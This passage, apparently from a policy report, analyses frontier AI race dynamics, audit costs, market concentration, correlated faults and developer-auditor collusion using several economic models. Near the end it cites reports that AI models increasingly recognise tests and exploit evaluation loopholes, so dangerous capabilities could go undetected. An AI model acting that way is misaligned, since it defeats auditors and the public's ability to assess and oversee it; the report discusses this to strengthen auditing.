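In the dilemma zone, a company gains more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. Bova and colleagues later used this zone in their model of auditors, with the same boundaries of 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above the zone, disaster is so likely that companies choose safety themselves. Below it, the two companies together gain more from unsafe development, although this ignores harm to the public.

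An audit is a safety step that a company could skip. If safe development takes 18 months including a three-month audit, a company that skips the audit finishes in 15 months, so *s* is 1.2 and the dilemma zone runs from 17 to 72 percent. A shorter audit brings *s* closer to 1, but even when *s* is only slightly above 1, the zone runs from nearly zero to 67 percent, because a company that finishes a day earlier still takes everything.

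That is a harsh assumption. The zero in the table also means that a safe company gets nothing even if a disaster eliminates its unsafe rival, which makes safety look less attractive than it probably is. When the race is long and companies earn most of their income along the way, safe strategies do better and the chance of being found out matters more. Today's leading developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, which resembles the long race, but a developer that expects one decisive breakthrough may still behave as if the race were short.

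### What a delay costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a gentler contest, in which arriving first helps but doesn't settle who wins. If lab *i* arrives after *T*ᵢ months, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

*p*ᵢ = e^(−κ*T*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−κ*T*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the labs and κ measures how much timing matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month. Each month of lead then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

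Suppose three labs are level and an audit delays one of them by three months. Its weight in the formula falls from 1 to e^(−0.225), which is 0.799, so its chance of winning falls from 33.3 percent to 0.799/2.799, or 28.5 percent. With an illustrative prize of $100 billion, those 4.8 percentage points are worth $4.8 billion. The same delay has a different cost when there are more or fewer labs:

| Level labs | Chance without delay | Chance after a three-month delay | Loss on a $100 billion prize |
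|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 44.4% | $5.6 billion |
| 3 | 33.3% | 28.5% | $4.8 billion |
| 6 | 16.7% | 13.8% | $2.9 billion |

For a fixed prize, each developer has more to lose from a delay when there are fewer developers, because each starts with a better chance of winning. The exception is a monopolist, which has no rival to lose to. As a share of a developer's expected winnings, however, the loss grows with the number of developers, from 11 percent with two to 17 percent with six. The absolute loss is more relevant to auditing because a developer can compare it directly with the cost of an audit or of finding a faster auditor. It also shows how much money could be available for a bribe.

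Askell and colleagues cite research on perpetual races in which the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. In Gan's formula, this holds only for very long leads. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, and a three-month delay lowers that chance by 5.6 percentage points, more than it would for a lab with no lead. With a two-year lead, the drop is 4.4 points.

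These amounts depend heavily on κ, which Gan did not estimate from market data. The value of 0.075 comes from assuming that three racing labs put half their computing power into research and that development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 25 percent, which Gan also considers, the equations imply a κ of about 0.01, since labs need less incentive to race when racing is less dangerous. The three-month delay then costs one of three labs roughly $650 million instead of $4.8 billion. Given how easily customers switched in 2026, the lower figure may be closer to the truth, though it would probably still be many times the price of the audit.

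A developer facing such costs can press for a narrower audit or look for a faster auditor. In the three-lab example, cutting the delay from three months to one saves the developer about $3.2 billion. A shorter audit gives the auditor less time to find problems, which lowers audit quality even if the auditor reports everything it finds. A thorough auditor could also lose clients because it is slow.

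### Delays that every developer shares

Only differences in arrival time matter in Gan's formula. If an audit delays every lab by three months, each weight shrinks by the same factor and no lab's chances change. The labs receive their income three months later, which reduces its value by less than 1 percent at Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. A developer that would fight an audit imposed on it alone might therefore accept one imposed on every lab.

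The rule has to cover all serious competitors. Suppose there are four evenly matched labs and only three have to wait three months. The chance for each of those three falls from 25 to 23.5 percent, while the fourth's rises to 29.5 percent. Each of the three loses less than the 4 points it would lose by waiting alone, but they now have a reason to complain about the fourth. The White House Accord has this gap because the Chinese developers didn't sign it.

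When auditors are scarce, rules that apply equally to every developer can also delay some more than others. If one auditor examined three evenly matched labs in turn, spending three months on each, the last would release six months after the first. Their chances, in order of release, would be 41, 33 and 26 percent. Auditors could avoid much of this delay by working alongside developers throughout training, as METR's new access at Anthropic may allow, leaving less to do just before release.

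A shared delay also gives each lab a reason to cheat. If two of three labs wait and the third secretly skips its three-month audit, the third lab's chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 38.5 percent, a gain worth $5.2 billion on the same prize. The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so they still have the same reasons to race. Gan estimates that if the Accord's audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

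### How people behave when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in the short term. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

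A player who won or tied could still lose everything through a setback. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round.

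The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first-round choice. Among participants who had just chosen unsafely, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again.

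Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without a race. Executives with lawyers and regulators to consider may also behave differently from people playing a short online game. Still, the imitation result gives some reason to worry that if one developer openly releases a model without waiting for its auditor, others may follow even if they aren't behind.

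### How early leaders can shape audit standards

The companies at the frontier when auditing begins can influence what auditors later expect of everyone. The Accord's signatories will write their own minimum standards and meet to agree on shared ones. A developer that arrives later may have to follow rules designed around its competitors' systems. If those rules required a large internal monitoring team, for example, a company with thousands of employees could meet them more easily than one with fifty.

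An auditor that develops its tests on its first client's models will know that company's methods best and may treat them as normal. Similarly, the EU code's exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one makes the earlier model part of the standard.

Good auditors are scarce, and a leading developer can secure them early. Anthropic already works with three of the five or so private evaluators. Those three can take other clients, but each has a limited number of experts. Audits may also make customers less likely to switch developers. Lieberman and Montgomery count the effort of approving a new supplier as a switching cost, and a bank that has spent months reviewing one developer's audit reports may not want to start again with another.

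Going first also has disadvantages. Early clients pay for tests that don't yet work well and for the auditors' mistakes, while later developers can benefit from the improved tests. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research on other industries in which imitators could reproduce a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what the pioneer spent. If auditors reuse their tools, a newcomer's first audit could cost less than the leaders' first audits did.

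### Audit costs and new entrants

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on how much the developer sells. If a full audit cost, say, $20 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company earning $40 billion and 20 percent of the revenue of one earning $100 million. The fee would hardly deter a company that can afford a $1 billion training run. It might deter a smaller developer, and a startup that depends on its investors' money could run short while it waits for the result. Compulsory audits could therefore protect the leaders from competition and increase market concentration.

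However, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that newcomers may face weaker safety expectations than established companies. Newcomers have fewer users and attract less public attention, and rules often apply only to models trained with large resources. A newcomer can then concentrate on performance while its established rival gives up some performance for safety.

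Jagadeesan and colleagues built a mathematical model of two companies that each train a simple statistical model and decide how much of their data to devote to performance and how much to safety. The established company has to meet a stricter safety limit. They find that the newcomer can match its rival's performance with a finite amount of data even if the rival has an infinite amount. When both have finite data, the amount the newcomer needs eventually grows more slowly than the amount its rival has. With settings based on language models, over a certain range, the newcomer needs only eight times as much data as before to keep up when the established company's data grows to 16 times its previous amount.

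The newcomer's advantage shrinks if both companies have to meet similar safety standards. With the same settings and a rival that has unlimited data, a newcomer needs about eight times as much data when the gap between the two safety limits is halved, and about 15 times as much once the gap is small. An audit that holds every developer to one standard could therefore make entry harder even if the audit were free.

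The model is far simpler than a real language model, and it assumes that safety reduces performance. Some of Anthropic's customers were unhappy with the safety restrictions on its Fable 5 model in 2026, which gives that assumption a little support. But OpenAI, which gained on Anthropic over the summer, was an established developer, not a newcomer.

Exempting newcomers from audits would keep the market more open, but partly by letting them compete by having weaker safety. This is a bad trade-off if a newcomer's model is as capable, and so potentially as dangerous, as the leaders' models. Regulators could instead decide which models need audits based on their capabilities, and help small developers with the fixed costs of audits, for instance by paying for tests that every auditor can use.

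## Whether fewer developers means less risk

The number of developers affects both how hard each one races and how many people a single failure reaches. Most models of AI races find that development is safer with fewer rivals. In one, going from four labs to two lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent, although going from six to five makes no difference. For faults that do more harm the more people use an AI system, having many developers is safer because each fault reaches fewer users. That advantage shrinks quickly if the developers share an auditor or a test that misses the same fault in every developer's system.

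### Why close rivals make a leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

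Unlike a disaster-averse public, the teams may also care which of them succeeds, to a degree set by a parameter called enmity, *e*. If *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *e* is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of 0.3, because it would still match a rival that took no precautions at all. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer, and the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). As long as μ is no larger than *e*, the chance of disaster is therefore

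1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With μ and *e* both at 1, that gives 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies.

More teams can instead lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 2.1 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. With μ at 1, the chance rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five. Frontier developers publish test results and release models that rivals can try, so they probably know too much about each other for this exception to apply.

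Reducing what a company gains by winning can lower risk as much as reducing the number of companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by every company to donate part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives away half, and all the companies value the donations as highly as their own profits, *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. With five teams and μ at 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 percent, about the same as removing three of the five teams. Real companies would probably value the donations less, and would then have to pledge more for the same effect.

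### The racing hurdle

Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the amount by which a month's delay must reduce danger before the lab will accept it. In the model, labs are going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower labs have more time to learn how to make their models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

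Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Let *V* be how much *H* falls if every lab takes a month longer. To find the hurdle, suppose that *N* equal labs are tied and one considers arriving a month earlier.

Speeding up makes a catastrophe more likely. But the lab is responsible for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so arriving a month earlier adds only *V*/*N* to the danger it faces.

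In return, the lab receives its income a month sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate. Under Gan's contest formula for arrival times, a month's lead also raises its chance of winning the commercial prize, Π, by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², where κ measures how much timing matters. Each lab also keeps a value *B* if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins, so it expects Π/*N* + *B* in total. As a share of that total, the better odds are worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

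The lab speeds up until the extra danger equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle,

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan's main case assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ of 0.075 and a prize worth three times *B*, which makes π one half. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, so a lab refuses to slow down unless a month's delay by everyone would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, the delay would have to reduce it to about 73 percent, and labs would refuse a delay that reduced it by only one percentage point.

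If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25 percent, because the labs together would bear all the danger they created and one of them would win the prize however fast they went. Setting *N* to 1 in the formula gives the same hurdle, so a monopolist would be equally patient. But it would be protecting only its own profits, because the model leaves out the harm that a catastrophe does to everyone else.

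### Two, three and four labs

Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab is then responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. Gan's results for different numbers of labs follow.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
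| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan fitted κ to an assumed starting point that includes the 75 percent in the third row. That figure and the 18 months both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures for two and four labs show how risk changes from that starting point, and are not forecasts of what two or four real companies would do.

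With four labs in the model, research takes 95 percent of computing power and safety takes the other 5 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The labs can do this because they earn nothing until the end of the takeoff period. Real developers depend on customers for tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would almost certainly keep some computing power for them. The 81 percent figure is therefore probably too high, even if the 75 percent figure is right.

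Four labs already race as fast as the model allows, so adding a fifth or sixth lab makes no difference. If five to twelve companies can train a frontier AI model, a single merger would leave the chance of catastrophe at 81 percent, and that chance falls only when fewer than four labs remain. To reduce the risk through mergers, governments would have to accept far more concentration than competition authorities usually allow, and the market has been getting less concentrated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts eight developers at the "AI Economic Frontier", which it defines by model quality and price. Three years earlier there were two. Most developers stay there for only a few months.

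Reducing the value of being first also slows the race. With κ halved, three labs have a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 53 percent for two labs at the original κ. Rules that make it easier for customers to switch models could therefore reduce the pressure to race without removing any competitors.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The number of labs matters much less when the starting risk is lower. In Gan's alternative case, the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is 25 percent. Their hurdle is 1.7 percent a month instead of 8.3, and a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8 percent. With the same values, the formula gives hurdles of about 1.1 percent for two labs and 2.3 percent for four. The risk with two labs would be between 3.8 and 25 percent, so removing one of the three labs could lower the risk by at most 21 percentage points.

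Below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits its own assumptions, because labs would race faster than Gan assumes even with no prize for being first. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't directly comparable, since they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who considers them roughly right should put little weight on the table.

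Another assumption is that adding a lab doesn't in itself add danger. In the table, total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, as if they divided a fixed amount of danger among themselves. Gan also tries the alternative in which each lab brings its own. The hurdle becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π,

where the 3 comes from keeping each lab as dangerous as it was in the three-lab case. This gives about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab is therefore most reckless when there are three, and a little more careful when there are more.

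Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. If every lab kept spending half its computing power on research, for example, the chance of catastrophe would be 60 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 84 percent with four. This version seems more realistic for companies that train their own models and could each lose control of one. In this version, a merger that left five labs instead of six would reduce risk, provided the merged company ran one frontier programme instead of two. If the labs' models fail for the same reasons, though, an extra lab adds less risk than calculated here.

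In Gan's model, the number of labs stops mattering if they all publish every capability finding immediately. They slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead and each bears the full danger of its own work. Open-weight models are only a partial step toward this, because they often appear after a lag and their developers can keep the research behind them private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

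### What audits do to the race

The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't change the racing hurdle in Gan's model. Its audits can still lower the risk if they lead labs to do more safety work.

Raising safety research from 5 to 10 percent of every lab's computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 67.5 percent, and raising it to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. Labs respond by racing faster, because each month of delay then prevents less harm. When a quarter of their computing power goes to safety research, they put all the rest into capability research.

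Faster racing only partly explains why the improvement is modest. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at half of their computing power, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Safety research also has diminishing returns in the model, where five times as much of it makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A reduction of more than 20 percentage points would still be a very large benefit from an audit programme, if audits could shift spending that much.

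A common rule on speed would achieve much more, lowering the risk to 4.1 percent with the same 25 percent of computing power going to safety. If only one of three labs committed to the pace set by that rule, its rivals would still use 35 percent of their computing power for capability research, down from 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent.

Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends partly on how many labs there are. Gan shows that with *N* labs, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*, and otherwise speed up. This threshold is zero with two labs, so the other lab always slows, but it rises to three times *B* with three labs and eight times *B* with four. A careful developer is therefore more likely to get rivals to slow down in a concentrated market, while in a crowded one its restraint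 may encourage them to take its place.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own chips. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which may be more realistic while chips and skilled researchers are scarce. Each company divides its share between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, while safety lowers the chance of "doom".

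When more companies share the same pool of resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. The industry moves faster and puts less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Fragmentation therefore increases risk in both models, although they differ in where a new competitor's resources come from. A merger fits this second model better than Gan's, since the combined company would keep both companies' chips and could put more of them into safety.

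Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, they expect to gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every company would reduce the danger without making any of them fall behind.

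The effect of restricting computing power also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each has enough to spend on safety as well as speed. In a crowded market, the extra resources increase the risk. Limits on chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. This advice would be hard to apply, because it is difficult to tell whether five to twelve frontier developers are above or below the critical size.

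Experiments provide little evidence on how the number of rivals affects risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han gave every participant one rival, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a version of the same race in groups of three, four and five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from model to model. The researchers call these findings exploratory, and some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the score. The models' choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

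### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, if customers notice accidents and each company bears the losses from its own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation. The provider and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training.

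An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It therefore has a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profit, because some of its gain is its rivals' loss. If the agencies' services are moderately similar and doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, then by Tsoy's formulas each of two competing agencies would use about 15 percent more safety data than would maximise their combined profit. With five agencies, each would use about 53 percent more.

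However, each of the five would still do about 17 percent less safety training than each of the two. With more competitors, each company sells less and makes a smaller profit, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents. Competition in this example makes companies spend more on safety training than is best for the industry as a whole, but each company does less of it as competitors are added.

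The provider's safety training benefits every customer, but the provider negotiates its fee with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. In an illustrative case where it captures half, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Together, the customers would gain by paying it to do more, but no single customer has enough reason to do so.

Tsoy suggests that competition between providers would mainly lower their fees and leave the amount of safety training unchanged, as long as customers cannot switch completely freely. Businesses that use an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety, because no provider is paid to make the model safer. Tsoy's analysis therefore gives no strong reason to prefer more or fewer frontier developers. It supports audits more strongly, because a minimum standard for the provider's model raises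 safety, and customers do not cut their own efforts by more than the provider adds. However, Tsoy assumes that the audits work perfectly and warns that a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results don't contradict Gan's. A travel agency bears most of the losses from its chatbot's mistakes, while a lab in Gan's model bears only a fraction of the danger it creates. Competition is most likely to help with faults that customers can see and attribute to one company. Auditors are more useful for other faults, such as a weakness that a terrorist might exploit, because customers can't punish a company for something they don't know about.

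### How many people one failure reaches

Suppose, for illustration, that after every audit a developer still has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault that nobody has found, and that faults occur independently. The table compares markets in which all developers have the same number of users.

| Developers | Chance of at least one fault | Chance that at least half of users are exposed | Average share of users exposed |
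|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 9.75% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Ten | 40% | 0.006% | 5% |

With two developers, a single fault exposes half of all users, and the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. With ten developers, at least five must have a fault at the same time for half to be exposed, which almost never happens. The average share of users exposed is 5 percent in every case, but having more developers makes very large failures rarer and small ones more common.

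Whether this is an improvement depends on the kind of harm. If a fault makes a model give slightly wrong medical advice, the damage grows with the number of users, and others have time to learn from a small failure. Society may cope much better with ten small failures than with one that affects every hospital at once. But if a fault would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, the terrorist needs only one faulty model, even if few other people use it. In that case the second column matters most, and ten developers are about four times as dangerous as two.

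Assuming equal shares can also make a market with many developers look safer than it is. If one company has half of all users and nine others split the rest, the chance that at least half of users are exposed is about 5 percent, almost entirely because of the largest company. The market for AI assistants is close to this, since ChatGPT has just under half of users. Adding small competitors does little to reduce the chance of a large failure unless they take users from the leader.

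Many people already use more than one model, so being exposed to a faulty model doesn't always mean depending on it. Someone who learns that one model is faulty can switch to another the same day, but having several models helps less when nobody notices the fault.

### Faults that developers share

The low figure for ten developers depends on their faults being independent. Suppose instead that every auditor uses the same test, with a 1 percent chance that a blind spot in it lets the same fault through at all ten developers. Each developer's overall chance of an undetected fault is still 5 percent, because the chance of an independent fault is correspondingly lower. But the chance that at least half of users are exposed rises from 0.006 percent to 1 percent, about 160 times as high. With two developers, the same blind spot lowers that chance from 9.75 to 8.8 percent, because more of the faults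 coincide.

In the extreme case, an auditor's mistakes affect all of its clients or none of them. Ten equal developers are then no safer than the number of auditors allows:

- With one auditor, there is a 5 percent chance that every user is exposed.
- With two auditors that serve five developers each, there is a 9.75 percent chance that at least half are exposed, exactly as if there were only two developers.
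- With five auditors that serve two developers each, the chance falls to about 0.12 percent.

This danger matters for frontier AI because so few private organisations have experience of testing frontier models. It is also a drawback of using a single auditor for every developer, the arrangement that does most to prevent audit shopping. Several auditors reduce the danger only if they use different methods, because separate organisations that all adopt one standard set of tests can share a blind spot. A second evaluator for each developer likewise helps if it uses different tests. One that caught half of what the first missed would lower the chance of an undetected fault from 5 to 2.5 percent, while one that repeated the same tests would catch almost nothing new.

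Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If models from several developers behave well only when they recognise a test, an auditor that relies on recognisable tests could pass all of them. Inspecting how each company trains and monitors its models would give the auditor evidence that doesn't depend on those tests.

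Developers may also share faults even when they use different auditors, because they train models on much of the same public text, use similar methods, and have staff who move between companies. But the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested responded differently to risk, to their opponents' choices and to being ahead or behind, even when their overall rates of unsafe choices were similar. The test was narrow, but it suggests that a fault in one model's judgement need not appear in all the others. With ten equal developers, the true chance of a large failure is probably well above 0.006 percent and below the 5 percent that would apply if they shared all faults.

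### Businesses that depend on the same model

Counting developers can also hide how much separate businesses have in common. Ten banks that check loan applications with the same AI model share one potential point of failure, even if they otherwise compete. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that no bank can see this shared dependence from its own position or fix it with its own controls. A bank that tries to avoid depending on a developer may still do so through a supplier that uses that developer's model.

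Such a failure might go unnoticed. If a developer updates its model and the new version is slightly worse at judging loan applications, the banks' systems still answer every request on time. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Monitoring designed to detect outages would miss it, even as thousands of decisions got worse. An audit from before the update would not have tested the new version, so auditors or the banks themselves would have to keep checking the quality of the model's answers.

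Financial regulators have started to treat reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system. Shelby describes steps taken in the United Kingdom, where about three quarters of the financial firms that the authorities surveyed were already using AI in 2024. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority began a long-term review of AI in retail finance that raised the same concern. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on the threat that frontier AI poses to cybersecurity, which reinforced existing expectations about how firms oversee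 their suppliers and recover from attacks.

These warnings describe what could happen, and none of them measures how often models fail together. Unlike AI auditors, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" under a 2023 law if the supplier's failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators then supervise that supplier. Commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be designated.

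Shelby recommends that each firm list the AI models it depends on, rank them by how important and how replaceable they are, and rehearse how it would carry on without them, for example by switching to another developer's model or going back to human staff. With only two or three large developers, switching might not work, because it requires a second model without the same fault and a second developer with enough computing power for a sudden rush of new customers.

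## Collusion between a developer and its auditor

A developer that stands to lose billions of dollars from a critical audit could offer its auditor far more than the auditor earns in fees. In an illustrative case, both sides would benefit from a deal to hide a problem unless the chance of exposure was at least about 46 percent. Doubling the auditor's penalty would barely change that threshold. The developer could also offer consulting work, access to models or jobs instead of a bribe. Nobody appears to have publicly documented such a deal in AI auditing. The Enron accounting scandal shows how hard it can be to distinguish collusion from a very profitable business relationship.

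### What counts as collusion

Developer-auditor collusion is an open or tacit deal in which an auditor hides or softens findings in return for a benefit. Suppose an auditor gives a clean report to a developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon. This is collusion only if the developer offers something in return for silence, or if both sides understand that silence will bring a reward. If the auditor's tests missed the danger, the auditor made an honest error. If the auditor knew of the danger but kept quiet for fear of losing the client, fee dependence explains its leniency, and the developer may never have asked for anything.

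An auditor may also come to see risks the way the developer does, which is a form of regulatory capture. Bova and colleagues point out that when auditors and developers hire from the same pool of experts, both sides can come to share a self-serving view of the risks. Penalties for lying don't affect such an auditor, because it believes what it reports. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in many industries, cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Food safety inspectors who visit a plant often may understand it better, but they also face more social pressure and a higher risk of bribery.

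A developer and its auditor can collude before the auditor finds anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport a finding from a payment to stop looking. The second kind would be harder to prove in an AI audit, because an auditor that never ran the crucial test can truthfully say that it found no problem. The paper's model suggests that this second kind can be ignored when checking is likely to produce information cheaply. Frontier AI audits probably don't meet that condition, because they need scarce experts and deep access.

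### The three-party model

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published as a journal article in 1986) set out the standard model of such collusion. In the model, a principal relies on a supervisor to find out how well an agent is working. In one example, a factory worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample and reports to the owner. In AI auditing, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the government or the public is the principal.

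If the owner can see every payment, he can simply pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money combined and split the gain.

To prevent this, the engineer's reward for reporting a fault has to be at least as large as the most the worker would pay for silence, which is the full amount the report would cost him. But then the two together lose nothing when parts are faulty, and they could make faulty parts on purpose and share the reward. Tirole shows that in an extreme case, where the owner can check only that the parts have arrived, the engineer is not worth hiring. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later learns something about the true quality, for example from customers' complaints,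 and can base the engineer's pay on it.

AI auditing is more vulnerable to collusion than this factory, because the company being audited usually pays even the auditor's official fee.

### A deal worth billions

In an AI audit, the two sides also have to consider what they would lose if someone exposed them. Let *G* be the value of a false pass to the developer, *D* the developer's loss from exposure, *A* the auditor's loss, and *q* the chance of exposure. The developer would pay up to *G* − *qD*, and the auditor would want at least *qA*. A deal therefore benefits the pair unless

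*q* ≥ *G*/(*D* + *A*).

Suppose a false pass is worth $4.8 billion, the amount that a three-month delay could cost one of three evenly matched developers if its rivals didn't have to wait. If the collusion were exposed, the developer would lose $10 billion and the auditor would lose $0.5 billion, which is everything the auditor has. (All these figures are illustrative.) Together, the two would expect to gain from colluding unless the chance of exposure were at least 4.8/10.5, or about 46 percent.

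If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the developer's expected loss is $2 billion and the auditor's is $100 million. Any payment to the auditor between $100 million and $2.8 billion would leave both better off. An auditor that only wanted to keep a $20 million fee would risk its $0.5 billion business only if the chance of exposure was below 4 percent, so at 20 percent a payment could corrupt an auditor that would otherwise stay honest.

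A government that wanted to outbid the developer in this example would have to pay the auditor at least $2.7 billion for reporting the problem. Such a large bounty would also tempt auditors to invent problems.

### Why penalties on the developer matter more

The table shows how the chance of exposure needed to prevent a deal changes with the stakes.

| Illustrative case | Chance of exposure needed |
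|---|---|
| Original case | 46% |
| Auditor loses $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion | 44% |
| Auditor loses $5 billion | 32% |
| Developer loses $20 billion instead of $10 billion | 23% |
| False pass worth $1.6 billion (a one-month delay) | 15% |
| False pass worth $650 million (timing matters much less) | 6% |

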